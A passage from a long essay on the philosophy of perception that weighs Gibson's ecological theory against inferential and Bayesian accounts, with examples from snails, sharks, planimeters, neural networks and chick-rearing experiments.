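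Turvey and his colleagues applied this to the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems just before the tide reaches it. At low tide the same stems are obstacles. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the snail represents a stem in two ways. Turvey's group proposed instead that the stem structures the light in two ways, one corresponding to things to climb and the other to things to bump into. They guessed that the first comes from an upright, opaque surface of some minimum height that takes up a certain width of the horizon. If one law connects the pattern of light with such surfaces, and another connects such surfaces with climbing, then the light specifies something to climb. The touch of the tide determines which pattern the snail responds to.

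Turvey and his colleagues used "perceive" only where an ecological law holds, and said that in other cases people infer or judge. On this account, being a shoe is not an affordance, and recognising a Leonardo is not perception. This rule answers the charge of triviality, but it has serious drawbacks. Much of what people ordinarily call seeing no longer counts as perception, and the claim that perception involves no inference becomes partly a matter of definition.

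They also argued that, to infer from the light that a stem is climbable, the snail would already need a hypothesis about climbable things. It could not have inferred its first such hypothesis, because that inference would have needed one too. They compared this to a loan of intelligence that science could never repay. It is fair to ask where the first hypothesis came from, but ecological theorists must answer a similar question about the snail's ability to respond to climbable things. If evolution can equip a snail with that ability, it might also equip an animal with an assumption about climbable things.

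### Are they really laws?

A shark can find a flatfish buried in sand by the weak electric field around its body. When an experimenter buried two electrodes that produced a similar field, sharks dug for them just as persistently. Turvey and his colleagues denied that the shark had made any mistake, because in its niche a law of nature links fields of that type to something edible.

A law takes us from the flatfish to the field, since a living body in sea water produces one. But we can get back from the field to the flatfish only if nothing else in the sand produces the same field. Whether that is so depends on what the sea bed contains, and an experimenter can change that with two electrodes without breaking any law of physics. "Everything in the sand with this field is edible" may be true on every natural shore, but it looks much more like the sentence about kimberlite than the one about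 diamonds.

Turvey and his colleagues answered that all laws apply only where the right conditions exist. The laws of electron orbits have nothing to apply to at the centre of the sun, where atoms have lost their electrons. This answers anyone who thinks a law must operate everywhere, but a physicist can describe the conditions in the sun without mentioning the law. The conditions for some ecological regularities can also be described independently. Where the ground is level and the posts stand on it, the ratio for the gap gives the right width, and geometry guarantees the step between them in both directions. But for the shark, the condition is that nothing inedible produces the field, and this only repeats what we were supposed to learn from the law.

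Turvey later made the two directions explicit. *Lecture 3* (2020), a blog post by the ecological psychologist Andrew Wilson on Turvey's *Lectures on Perception*, gives the example of pointing at a cat. A finger's posture is about the cat's location only if the finger points to where the cat is and does so because the cat is there. By this standard, the field from the electrodes carries no information about food, although a shark cannot tell it from a field that does.

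Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a correlation is useless to an animal that doesn't represent it still fails. Turvey and his colleagues describe the tropical vine *Monstera gigantea*, whose seedlings grow towards the darkest part of the horizon, where there is usually a tree trunk to climb. A seedling will also grow into a dark box, where it lacks the light it needs. The vine relies on a correlation between darkness and trees, but nobody supposes that it represents this correlation as a premise. The correlation doesn't have to be a strict law for the vine to use it, and the same is true for a bird that eats red berries.

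Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that a vine has no beliefs, and that they were explaining perceptual beliefs. Turvey and his colleagues were instead explaining how an animal adjusts its activity to its surroundings. Much of the exchange goes wrong because each side judges the other's theory by its own examples.

### An instrument that measures area

Even if an animal does not infer, something must happen inside it when it picks up information. Gibson compared the process to resonance, as when a string vibrates in response to a sound. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this comparison was little more than "whistling in the dark". Runeson (1977) had already made a more definite suggestion in *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms*, comparing perception to an instrument called the polar planimeter.

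Jakob Amsler-Laffon invented the instrument in the nineteenth century to measure the area of flat shapes, however irregular. As the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Polar Planimeter* explains, it has two arms that meet at a movable elbow. The other end of the first arm stays fixed to the table. The other end of the second carries a pointer, which the user moves once round the edge of the shape. A wheel on the second arm rolls when the arm moves sideways and slides without turning when the arm moves lengthwise. When the pointer is back where it started,

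area = length of the second arm × net distance rolled.

If the arm is 20 cm long and the wheel has rolled 5 cm, the area is 100 square centimetres.

This works because an arm moving sideways sweeps over a strip of paper as long as the arm and as wide as the distance the wheel rolls. The arm sweeps forwards along one side of the shape and back along the other, which turns the wheel the other way. If the fixed end is outside the shape, the areas swept outside the edge cancel out, leaving only the area inside. *The Planimeter and the Theorem of Green* (Knill, 2000) shows that this is a mechanical version of Green's theorem, which relates a sum taken round the edge of a region to the area within it.

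A planimeter gives the same reading for a 10 cm square and a 5 cm by 20 cm rectangle when its pointer is traced around them, because their areas are equal, even though their perimeters are 40 cm and 50 cm. Someone with a ruler would measure the sides and multiply, but the planimeter doesn't measure any side. It is no use for measuring length, because if the pointer travels 10 cm along a line and back again, the wheel ends up where it began. *"Smart" perceptual mechanisms* (2010) uses the example to show that length is simpler than area for a physicist but need not be simpler for a measuring device. Similarly, a walker's visual system could respond to the width of a gap in eye heights without first measuring either angle.

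Runeson called instruments like this "smart". They have a few specialised parts and suit a recurring problem. A "rote" instrument has many parts of a few simple kinds, connected by a program that someone can change for a new task. In *Runeson on rote versus smart mechanisms* (2010), Aizawa objects that circuits of nerve cells fit the description of a rote instrument quite well. His post *What's the "Target" of Runeson's Smart-Rote Distinction* (2010) adds that some mechanisms have features of both. But even if the brain consists of many similar cells, a group of them could still respond to a ratio without working out its two terms, and whether they do is what matters for Gibson.

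The planimeter shows that a device can register a complicated quantity without calculating it from simpler ones, so it doesn't follow that perceivers must compute a quantity because scientists do. But this does not show that perception involves no computation, and van der Salm (2018), in *A Mathematical Explanation of the Polar Planimeter of Jakob Amsler-Laffon*, counts the planimeter itself among the earliest forms of analog computation. Nor is the existence of a smart instrument evidence that the brain contains one, which is why Runeson wrote only of a possibility.

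Another difference matters more for the dispute about light: the planimeter's pointer travels round the shape it measures, whereas an eye receives light from things at a distance. A closer comparison would be someone using a planimeter on a map to find the area of a forest. If the map's scale is 1 to 10,000, a reading of 100 square centimetres means a forest of 1 square kilometre. At 1 to 20,000, the same reading means 4 square kilometres. The planimeter registers the area on the map without inference, but finding the forest's area also requires the map's scale.

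Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that this something is knowledge of the scale. But a planimeter would need no such knowledge if its manufacturer printed square kilometres on the dial and meant it only for maps at 1 to 10,000. It would follow a fixed rule, like the device that treated every object as if it stood 10 m away, and would be wrong by a factor of 4 on the other map. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the step from the light to the world is real, but it may consist only in how the mechanism fits its surroundings.

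### Direct process or direct object?

Fodor and Pylyshyn took "direct" to mean only "noninferential", which makes it a claim about the process of perception. Turvey and his colleagues were mainly making a claim about the object of perception. They said that an animal no more needs an image or representation between itself and the ground to see the ground than to run on it. In Wilson's summary of the later lectures, direct perception is a relation with two terms, the animal and its environment, while indirect perception adds a third, a mediator that the animal experiences in place of the environment.

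The claim that we see the ground itself is compatible with the claim that seeing it takes many steps. Similarly, a person wearing boots walks on the ground, not on the soles of the boots, even though walking involves a long series of events in nerves and muscles. Wilson says that a direct theory may include internal states, provided that they do not break the lawful connection between the information and the environment. Ullman's criterion therefore does not refute a theory that claims only that we see the object itself.

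The claim about the object does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn either. In their example, Smith sees a star, not his representation of it. The representation explains what he takes the star to be. Turvey's definition of indirect perception fits a theory on which people see their retinal images, but not the theory he and his colleagues were answering in 1981.

### Later attempts at a settlement

Some later writers have looked for a kind of representation that both sides could accept. Gary Hatfield's *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing* (1990) distinguishes representations that form a language of thought from states that merely stand for something. Connectionist networks, in which many simple units affect one another through adjustable links, can have states of the second kind without containing sentences. Hatfield thought Gibsonians could accept these states because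 their objection was to symbols as mental intermediaries.

Wilson and Sabrina Golonka went further in 2019 and called the information an animal uses an "ecological representation". This seems to make information the mediator that Turvey wanted to exclude. Turvey holds that information supports perception as a leg supports a table, and is not a link in a chain that ends with a percept. Wilson acknowledges the tension and leaves a full answer for later. The comparison shows what kind of explanation Turvey wants, but a researcher who asks how a snail's nervous system responds to an upright surface still needs to find out what happens in what order.

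Norman (2002) proposed that the ecological theory applies to the dorsal visual system, which guides action, and the inferential theory to the ventral system, which serves conscious sight. Króliczak and colleagues used the same two systems to explain the difference between quick and slow finger movements at the hollow mask. To include both systems, Norman defined perception broadly enough to cover unconscious effects of stimulation on behaviour.

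This proposal suits the examples of 1981, since Turvey and his colleagues wrote about climbing and diving animals while Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote about shoes and stars. But a system that guides the hand must also combine the views from the two eyes, for example, and this process could still involve inference even though it is unconscious. The boundary is also less clear than the proposal implies. When Warren and Whang raised the floor, people accepted narrower gaps by considered judgement, without walking through them, and their judgements followed the ratio that is supposed to guide walking.

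## Is the process really inference?

People see a shaded disc as a bump partly because light usually comes from above. A follower of Gibson can accept this, since a mechanism may suit its surroundings without reasoning about them. *Unconscious Inference* (Cavanagh, 2025) defines unconscious inference as the rapid, high-level choices by which the visual system organises input from the eyes into a coherent scene. But an inference must be more than a quick and suitable choice. A coin-sorting machine also makes such choices when it lets each coin drop through the first slot that is wide enough, and nobody thinks it infers anything.

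### What ordinary inference involves

Carijó imagines coming home at night to find a half-full bottle of wine on the table. His wife could have drunk the missing half alone, or cooked with it. He remembers that a friend of hers who usually brings wine is in town, and concludes that the two of them drank it together.

His inference starts from premises with content, meaning they represent the world as being a certain way and could be false. The conclusion depends on that content, because he would have concluded something else if he had remembered the friend was abroad. He is also open to reasons, since he would reconsider if he noticed a wine stew on the stove.

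Perceptions have content, because someone who sees a bulging face in a hollow mask represents the mask wrongly. It is less clear that the earlier states of the eye and brain, which would have to serve as the premises of the inference, have content too. What people see does change with the stimulus much as a sensible reasoner's conclusions would, but a well-adapted mechanism could produce the same changes. Perception is also only partly open to reasons, since it responds to further evidence from the senses but hardly at all to what the person believes. Learning that the mask is hollow leaves the illusion intact, while looking at it from close up with both eyes ends it.

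The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a stricter condition, that people who infer must take their premises to support the conclusion and must draw it for that reason. Nobody does this consciously when looking at a disc. Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, replies that people sometimes can't help drawing a conclusion they dislike, or wake from a nap with the solution to a problem. Animals can plausibly reason without any opinion about whether their reasoning is correct. These examples are good reasons not to require deliberation, but they don't show that seeing is like solving a problem during a nap. The sleeper can usually say afterwards what the problem was and why the solution works, while people looking at the disc cannot say that they relied on the direction of the light.

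A car's speedometer shows how representing an assumption might differ from merely having it built into a perceiver. Suppose the speedometer's gears suit wheels with a circumference of 2 m. If a mechanic fits wheels of 2.2 m, the needle will show 100 km/h when the car is doing 110. A driver who has written "2 m" in a notebook can use the figure for a new task, such as working out that the wheels turn 500 times in a kilometre. The driver can also combine it with other information, and can cross it out when the wheels change. The speedometer depends on the same figure but can do none of this. The philosopher Stephen Stich drew a similar line between beliefs, which can combine with almost any other belief, and the states inside perceptual systems, which play a very limited part in inference. But Kiefer points out that these states still play some part in inference, even if it is limited.

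### Harman's account and a network that fits it

Kiefer thinks that perception is inference in the full, ordinary sense, and relies on the philosopher Gilbert Harman's 1973 account of inference. Suppose a woman believes that a shop is open, and that its lights are on whenever it is open. These beliefs imply that the lights are on. If she then sees that the shop is dark, she must give up one of them, but logic doesn't determine which. Harman concluded that inference is a change from one overall view to another, rather than a step from premises to a conclusion. People try to make their view more coherent and able to explain more, while changing it as little as they can.

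Nothing in this account requires consciousness or sentences in the head, so a network of simple units could in principle meet it. Kiefer's clearest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit is either on or off and stands for a proposition, such as "this is a bump". The other units push it towards on or off, and the chance that it comes on is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total input)).

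This has the same form as Bayes' rule if the unit's own constant input is the logarithm of the prior odds and each connection adds the logarithm of the ratio by which a piece of evidence favours the proposition. In the disc example, the odds of a bump were 9 to 1 until touch favoured a dent by 20 to 1. The logarithms of 9 and 20 are 2.20 and 3.00, so the total input to the "bump" unit is 2.20 − 3.00 = −0.80. The unit comes on with a probability of 0.31, the figure that Bayes' rule gave. It gets this result by adding its inputs, without multiplying or dividing probabilities.

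The units keep changing until the network settles into a state of low energy. "Energy" measures how poorly a combination of propositions fits the input and how much it violates the constraints between them. Lowering the energy therefore makes the whole set more coherent, which is what Harman thought inference does.

But the calculation works only because Hinton and Sejnowski let each unit stand for a proposition. Kiefer admits that one could interpret any system of interdependent variables this way, which would make inference very common. He answers that a process counts as inference only if its states really represent something, and that this takes more than an outsider's labels. Many predictive theorists hold that the network as a whole works like a map, so each state gets its content from its place in a structure that matches the world's. Kiefer mentions this idea but does not fully defend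 it. His argument therefore shows only that if the states of the visual system have content, then a process like the one in the network is inference.

### When inference is hard to tell from association

Inferential theories seem to require a difference between inference and the learned associations that Berkeley relied on. Kiefer doubts that the two differ in simple cases. "It's raining, so the streets are wet" is a good inference because wet streets nearly always accompany rain, and the same regularity makes a learned association between them strong. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum suggested that associations, unlike inferences, work equally well in both directions. Suppose that the streets are wet on 100 days a year, including all 80 days when it rains. The streets are then wet every time it rains, but it rains on only 80% of the days when they are wet. Kiefer replies to Mandelbaum that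 a connection from one nerve cell to another strengthens when the second fires just after the first, so learning can produce associations that are stronger in one direction.

If Kiefer is right, Berkeley's theory and Helmholtz's are much closer than they seemed, because a learned link between the feeling of the eyes turning inward and a short distance could be a simple induction. This makes it easier to call perception inferential, but it also makes the label less informative, because a dog that expects food when it hears a tin open would also be making an inference.

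### A network that learns but does not weigh

Kiefer makes an important concession about a later network, the Helmholtz machine, which Hinton and three colleagues described in 1995. Its units form layers. The connections leading up from the input learn to recognise the input's causes, and those leading back down learn to generate inputs like the ones the network has received. During learning, each set of connections provides targets for the other.

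Once the machine has learned, it recognises an input in a single upward pass, without using its downward connections. Kiefer accepts that this is arguably not inference in Harman's sense, because no prior view affects the process at that moment. The machine's assumptions came from experience but, like the speedometer's gears, they are fixed during use. In the 1983 network, by contrast, the existing states of the other units affect every new result. In predictive coding, expectations also affect each result.

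The two kinds of network could give the same answer for every disc in an experiment. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to change the context without giving the network time to relearn.

Kiefer thinks it is enough if the steps between the states that people can become aware of, such as edges and shapes, are inferential. The light-from-above assumption need not itself be a belief. Similarly, a person who reasons that a shop's lights are on does not need a further premise stating that their form of argument is valid. But if the assumption about light works like a rule rather than a premise, perception could be inference without the perceiver having any stored knowledge of where light comes from. The argument from poor stimulation would then still be incomplete, because its conclusion is that the perceiver supplies knowledge.

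### Orlandi's biases

Orlandi sets a stricter standard for inference than Kiefer does, requiring both premise-like states and encoded assumptions that guide the step from one state to the next. Orlandi thinks the processes leading up to a percept have neither. On this view, the percept is a representation because it guides action, can be wrong, and can stand for something absent, such as the hidden part of an object. The earlier states only track what is present, as some immune cells respond to damaged skin.

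On this view, priors are biases. A bias might be a connection between two groups of nerve cells that makes one group more likely to fire when the other does. Orlandi compares priors to valves, which direct a flow without representing where it should go. Priors make some percepts more likely than others but do not serve as premises. They also play no part in the rest of a person's thinking. Experiments suggest that people assume light comes from above and slightly to the left, yet nobody knows that they assume this. Orlandi also observes that biases, like illusions, resist contrary evidence.

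The claim about resistance needs qualifying, because people who touched the shaded shapes came to assume a different light direction. Orlandi can reply that those people needed training and that repeated experience also changes biases, so the change alone doesn't show whether the assumption is represented. A represented assumption ought to change when the perceiver merely learns something relevant to it, so telling people where the lamp is would be a better test than letting them touch fifty bumps. Orlandi's claim that priors have only local effects is harder to defend, because the same training also changed judgements of lightness. But both tasks are visual, and no one has suggested that the participants became better at saying where the light was.

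In a comment on Orlandi's paper, Hohwy replied that a Bayesian bias is not a mere bias, because its strength matches the evidence the system has gathered and it gives way to a new signal according to how reliable that signal is. In his view, this is all that Bayesian inference means. His point rules out a bias of fixed strength, but it doesn't show what produces the right balance between bias and signal. Orlandi mentions a 2005 study that modeled nerve cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits in this way. Those cells act as if they were testing hypotheses about the light, though few people would say that they reason.

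### Who narrows down the possibilities?

Orlandi also argues that Bayesian theories depend on ecological ones. A Bayesian account of the shaded disc has only two candidates, a bump and a dent. But if the stimulus is as ambiguous as proponents of the argument from poor stimulation claim, there are infinitely many candidates, and something has to reduce them to two. General assumptions about light can't do this, because they aren't about bumps. Orlandi thinks the signal does it, because such patterns usually come from bumps or dents in our world. Orlandi then asks why the signal couldn't also reduce the candidates to one.

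Researchers in natural scene statistics measure large collections of photographs to find out what usually produces a pattern. Their work has helped to explain why a grey disc looks darker on a light background than on a dark one, even when it sends the same amount of light to the eye in both cases. In natural scenes, things with light surroundings mostly send a lot of light themselves. A disc that sends less than expected for its surroundings is therefore more likely to be a dark surface in strong light, and people see it as darker.

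These measurements show why it is useful to see the disc as darker, but they are facts about the world. A viewer who has never heard of them sees the disc that way because of something in the viewer. The same is true of the bump, since a dent could send exactly the same light to the eye. Orlandi accepts that the brain acquires biases that reflect such facts. So the signal alone does not determine what the viewer sees, and it remains open whether the viewer contributes a bias or a piece of knowledge.

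### Facts and beliefs about facts

Warren distinguishes natural constraints from priors, though people often use the same name for both. A natural constraint, such as gravity keeping objects on the ground, is one of the "facts of nature to which visual systems can adapt". A prior, if it is part of how the visual system works, is an internal belief about such a fact. Warren borrows a comparison with a fish, which can swim without knowing the laws of hydrodynamics as long as its body and control of movement suit the properties of water. Likewise, he thinks the networks of the visual system have to suit the patterns of stimulation that gravity and surface texture produce, but need not represent gravity or texture.

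David Knill, Daniel Kersten and Alan Yuille pointed out in 1996 that Bayesian mathematics has two uses. It can describe how much an image reveals about a scene in a given environment, which sets a limit on how well any observer could do, or it can describe a process inside the observer. Warren accepts the first use, in which specification amounts to a posterior probability close to 1. He considers the second metaphorical whenever its defenders explain that by "knowledge" they mean only the strengths of connections between nerve cells.

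A researcher must mention gravity to explain why a walker who uses the height of the horizon judges gaps correctly, but the walker's visual system need not contain a belief about gravity.

The comparison with a fish fits some assumptions but not others. If its water became as thick as syrup, a fish could not prepare by consulting a stored value for thickness, and it would swim badly until its movements adapted. Ullman's equations are similar, because rigidity is built into them. The direction of light is a harder case for Warren. People trained with red and green light used a different direction for each colour, which a single fixed tuning would not allow.

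### Pea plants and walkers

Philosophers often discuss the same question as a dispute about what Bayesian models are for. Realists hold that a successful model describes, at least roughly, what goes on in the mind, where priors combine with the sensory signal to cause the percept. Instrumentalists such as Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès treat the models as tools for predicting which percept will follow which stimulus. In *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, Williams and Drayson similarly distinguish "black-box" modelling, which relates inputs to outputs without mentioning the causes in between, from mechanistic modelling, which makes claims about those causes in the brain.

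The philosopher Ned Block supports instrumentalism with an experiment on pea plants. In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low. A rational gambler would also choose the safe option when it provides enough to live on and take a risk when it does not. Since the plants have no nervous system, Block is confident that they represent neither averages nor uncertainty, and he thinks that human perception might follow Bayesian rules in an equally unthinking way.

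Michael Rescorla defends realism in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025). He agrees about the peas but denies that perception is like root growth. One could "explain" why a lectern stays put by saying that it wants to be in the best possible place and believes it is already there, but this adds nothing to the physics. Likewise, nobody has offered a Bayesian model of root growth that names a prior and predicts new results. Perceptual psychologists do have such models of perception, and Rescorla argues that their success is a reason to believe in priors, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles.

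One of his examples concerns people who try to reach a remembered place in virtual reality and tend to go too far. On one account, they add up the distance imperfectly, as if some of it leaked away. In 2018, Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed that people instead expect to be moving slowly and so underestimate their speed. To compare the two accounts, they removed some of the ground's texture, which made optic flow less reliable. This should not have affected a leak, but it should have made people rely more on their expectation and overshoot further, which they did.

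This is good evidence against the leak. It is weaker evidence for a represented prior, because a speed detector that simply gave lower readings when there was less texture would also make people overshoot. Rescorla praises the similar slow-speed theory of visual motion for explaining many illusions at once. But faint stripes sometimes look faster than bold ones, which the theory does not predict, so its success is less complete than he suggests.

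### Changing the prior

Rescorla's better argument concerns how priors are revised. In a 2011 study by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer, people travelled along a straight path in virtual reality and then tried to cover the same distance again. The distances were mostly short in one session, medium in another and long in a third. People's attempts drifted towards the average for the session, although they received no feedback on their accuracy outside a few practice trials. Rescorla explains the drift by a prior that moves to match the distances people have recently met. An instrumentalist can record the change, he says, but has no principled reason to expect it. Rewards cannot explain the change either, because there were none.

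Block replies that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla considers this a bare possibility until someone turns it into a model. He is right to ask for a model, but a simple rival isn't hard to imagine here. Suppose a device keeps a running average of past distances and makes each estimate from four parts new measurement and one part average. It would estimate a distance of 10 m as 9.4 m in a session that averaged 7 m, and as 10.6 m in one that averaged 13 m.

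The running average is more than a built-in bias, because it stores something about past distances and changes with each new one. But the device isn't Bayesian, since it mixes the average and the current measurement in the same proportions however uncertain the measurement is. Whether perceivers store a revisable estimate is therefore a separate question from whether they use it as Bayes' rule requires. The drift is evidence that they store one, but evidence that they follow Bayes' rule would have to show that they rely more on the average when their measurement is less certain.

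Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian, whom Orlandi quotes, define a Bayesian observer as one with separate representations of the prior, the likelihood and the gains from each possible response. If these are separate, the observer should be able to combine a familiar prior, likelihood and set of gains in a new way without practice. Testing this would be stricter still.

An experiment by Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert (2004) shows what such a test might look like. People reached for a target without seeing their finger, except for a glimpse halfway that showed it displaced by a random amount. They learned how the displacements were distributed and used this to correct their movements. Suppose the average displacement is 1 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and a clear glimpse with the same standard deviation indicates 2 cm. The best estimate is then 1.5 cm. If the glimpse is blurred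 and its standard deviation rises to 1 cm, the best estimate falls to 1.2 cm. People who had only learned which correction goes with which glimpse would still act on 1.5 cm the first time they met the blur. People who had learned in another task how unreliable a blurred glimpse is, and could combine that with what they knew about the displacements, would act on 1.2 cm at once.

If the brain represents a prior, some neural activity should change when the assumption changes, and more than one process should use that activity. A built-in bias would exist only in the strengths of connections between neurons. According to Rescorla, neuroscientists have proposed several biologically plausible ways for the brain to hold probabilities but have not yet confirmed any of them. Even a clear result might not settle the dispute, because Kiefer accepts that connections implicitly represent lasting regularities,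 and Orlandi and Warren do not.

The answer may also vary between senses. In *Pain without inference*, Casser (2025) argues against recent proposals that the processing behind human pain involves inferential steps between representations. Evidence that vision uses an estimate of the light would do little to counter this argument, because each process needs its own evidence.

### Inference without poor stimulation

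Carijó keeps the word "inference" but claims much less by it. In a second version of his story, he comes home two hours earlier and sees his wife and her friend drinking the wine. He would not normally say he inferred anything, yet a visitor who had never met his wife would have formed a different belief about who the woman was. In this minimal sense he drew a conclusion, and he relied on the assumption that anyone who looks like that in his house is his wife, even if no state of his brain expressed it.

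Perceivers also differ in what they experience when they receive the same stimulus, so Carijó thinks it legitimate to say that perception involves unconscious inference. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that many scenes could produce the same stimulus, because two perceivers could respond differently to a pattern of light even if it had only one possible source.

Carijó's view is easy to defend because it requires so little for a process to count as inference. Two thermostats set to 18 and 21 degrees respond differently to a room at 20 degrees, and neither makes an inference. Carijó can exclude them because they have no experiences or beliefs, but then what counts as inference depends mostly on the content of the result, and the process could be of any kind. He accepts this, and says that his thesis implies nothing about mechanisms. It therefore doesn't predict whether people can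 use an assumption in a new task, or how quickly they will revise it. Kiefer's claim is more likely to be false, but would explain more if it were true.

Carijó's version does leave room for what Gibson thought most important. Someone who wants to know whether a colleague is in the next room can infer it from the colleague's habits or get up and look. People often explore to avoid reasoning from little evidence. In that respect, ordinary seeing is more like walking in while the two women are still drinking than like solving the puzzle of the half-full bottle.

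## Where would the added knowledge come from?

According to inferential theories, perceivers interpret the stimulus using what they already know about the world. But people and animals learn about the world mostly by perceiving it. If perceiving requires knowledge of the world, and that knowledge comes only from perceiving, nobody could ever start perceiving. Gibson raised this objection in 1979, writing that we cannot explain such knowledge "by supposing that knowledge of the world already exists".

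Warren extends the objection from individuals to species. If the input were as ambiguous as textbooks say, an animal would need knowledge before its eyes were useful. Vision could then have evolved only if animals had acquired that knowledge in some "extra-sensory manner".

Theorists who speak of built-in biases instead of knowledge face the same difficulty. A tendency to see discs as lit from above is useful only because light usually comes from above, and these theorists still have to explain why the tendency matches the world.

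### An assumption that empiricists and rationalists share

Shaw, Turvey and Mace (1982) gave a longer version of the objection in *Ecological Psychology*. They reject what they call the doctrine of intractable nonspecificity, the belief that the energy reaching an animal, however patterned, is not specific to the things that matter to it. They point out that people who hold this as a doctrine have no reason to look for better descriptions of the light.

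Empiricists and rationalists disagree about where knowledge comes from, but Shaw and colleagues thought that both accept the doctrine. Both describe light as simple elements, such as rays of a certain intensity and wavelength, and most suppose these elements produce equally simple sensations. Empiricists then say that the mind builds general ideas by associating sensations, while rationalists say that it needs general ideas before it can make sense of sensations. According to Shaw and colleagues, neither account explains how knowledge begins. Empiricists treat perception as the source of knowledge but make it depend on memories, and rationalists don't explain where the first ideas came from. Their description of the two schools fits nineteenth-century theories better than later ones, since Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that the eye might respond to a gradient or a flow.

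An obvious answer is that the knowledge is innate. Shaw and colleagues reply that this answer specifies when an animal has the knowledge but not how it arose. Natural selection is supposed to explain its origin, but they think that explanation leads to an endless regress. If an animal reasons its way from inadequate data to a correct view of its surroundings, its reasoning must already suit those surroundings and the way they structure light. Its parents survived long enough to breed, so their reasoning must have suited the surroundings too, and the same is true of their own parents. However far back we go, each ancestor's reasoning was already "tightly constrained" in the right way. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the constraints would have to come from outside evolution, which they consider unacceptable.

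They also ask how a perceiver knows which piece of knowledge to apply. Suppose someone has stored descriptions of kitchens, streets and forests. The kitchen description can help only after the perceiver has selected it, and trying descriptions at random would take too long. Theorists usually say that context narrows the choice, but context can do this only if something in the stimulation is associated with kitchens. Shaw and colleagues are right that stored knowledge is useless unless the stimulation is at least partly informative. But narrowing a thousand descriptions down to ten takes much less information than specifying the right one, and a process like Rock's or a Bayesian calculation could then choose among the ten.

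### Selection without a knowing ancestor

The argument about ancestors assumes that every ancestor had to fit its surroundings as closely as its descendants do. Children learn French from people who already speak it, but French still had a beginning, because it developed from Latin by small changes. A useful bias could also begin through small changes, in an animal that knows nothing.

Suppose a small sea creature lives attached to a rock and has a patch of skin that responds to light. A hunting fish is nearby 1% of the time. When the light suddenly dims, the chance that a fish is nearby is 10%, and the rest of the time the cause is a cloud or a drifting weed. The creature loses 50 units if it is caught. Closing up protects it completely but means losing 1 unit in missed food. Closing up prevents an average loss of 0.5 units at a random moment and 5 units when the light dims, so it is worthwhile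 only in the second case. If a chance difference in their nerves makes some of these creatures close when the light dims, they will tend to leave more descendants than the others, even if none of their ancestors knew that fish cast shadows.

The response is tested by its success in action, because creatures that respond badly are more likely to die. Shaw and colleagues use a similar standard, since they count an animal's experience as veridical if it is good enough for the animal to live and reproduce. By that standard, the creature's ancestors did not need tightly constrained reasoning. A response that was right one time in ten was worth having, and later generations could improve on it, for example by responding only to rapid dimming. In a sense, Warren's "extra-sensory manner" describes this process fairly, because the link between shadows and fish affects which creatures survive without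 any creature having to perceive it.

The example supports the critics on one point, which is that the stimulus must carry some information from the start. If dimming were no more common near a fish than elsewhere, closing up in response to it would waste food, and selection could not favour it. But the stimulus need not specify the fish, since nine alarms in ten are false. Vision could have begun with ambiguous stimulation, as long as it carried some information.

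Selection has limits too. It is slow, so it can fit animals only to regularities that last for many generations. It cannot give a child knowledge of how far apart their eyes are this year, or of what a particular friend looks like. And the creature on the rock has only a useful response, which is no more obviously knowledge than the gearing of a speedometer.

### Learning assumptions from the input itself

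Learning can keep up with faster changes, but it seems to face the same circularity. To learn what usually causes a stimulus, a perceiver would apparently need to know what caused it in the past, which the perceiver cannot yet tell.

On Clark's account, the added knowledge could come from learning by prediction. In a network with several levels, the current estimate at one level serves as the prior for the level below. The network uses prediction errors to improve its assumptions as well as its estimates, so it can start with poor assumptions. Because it can check its predictions against its next input, it doesn't need a teacher to tell it what was really there.

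A simpler case shows how a prior can come out of the input. Suppose a perceiver measures the distances of a thousand objects, and the measurements average 8 m with a standard deviation of 2.5 m. By measuring the same objects twice, the perceiver finds that noise alone has a standard deviation of 1.5 m. If the noise is independent of the distances, the squares of the standard deviations add up, so the distances themselves must have a standard deviation of 2 m:

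2.5² − 1.5² = 2².

The perceiver now has a prior with a mean of 8 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, although it never knew the true distance to any object. If the next measurement is 12 m and both uncertainties follow the bell curve, the best estimate is about 10.6 m.

Theorists who give this reply to the circularity objection concede a good deal to Gibson. The prior came from the measurements, so a thousand of them together contained information that no single one did. These theorists therefore cannot hold that stimulation as a whole is too poor to reveal what the world is like. They can still say that stimulation at any one moment is poor, and that the perceiver makes up for it with what they learned from earlier stimulation.

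Gibson himself made a stronger claim, that the light available to someone exploring now is usually enough. This difference matters for the shaded disc. Years of daylight may show a viewer that light comes from above, but those years are not part of the stimulus when the viewer glances at a disc today, so something in the viewer must preserve their effect.

Even a lifetime of input can leave some things ambiguous. If every measurement in the example were 25% too long, the true average would be 6.4 m, but no one could detect the error from the measurements alone. Similarly, bumps lit from above and dents lit from below would produce the same shaded discs, so a viewer could not learn the direction of the light from any number of discs alone. The viewer would also need to touch the shapes, compare the views of two eyes or see where the sun is. A learner also needs a suitable structure and learning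 rule, which in animals presumably come from selection.

### Chicks that grew up above the light

An animal could inherit the assumption that light comes from above or learn it. To find out which, the psychologist Eckhard Hess raised chicks in cages lit from below. He let them peck at photographs of grain, some with shadows above the grains and some with shadows below. In their first week, these chicks and ordinary chicks pecked equally at both kinds. Later, the chicks lit from below preferred grains with shadows above, while the ordinary chicks preferred grains with shadows below. Hess's result suggests that chicks learn where light comes from. But they may only have learned what food looks like in their own cages, without using the shadows to see shape.

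In 1970 Wayne Hershberger tested the perception of shape more directly, again comparing chickens raised with light from below to chickens raised with light from above. He trained them to tell bumps from dents using real objects, then tested them with photographs in which shading indicated the shape. Both groups responded to the photographs as if the light came from above. If the chickens had learned the direction of light in their cages, those raised with light from below should have confused bumps with dents.

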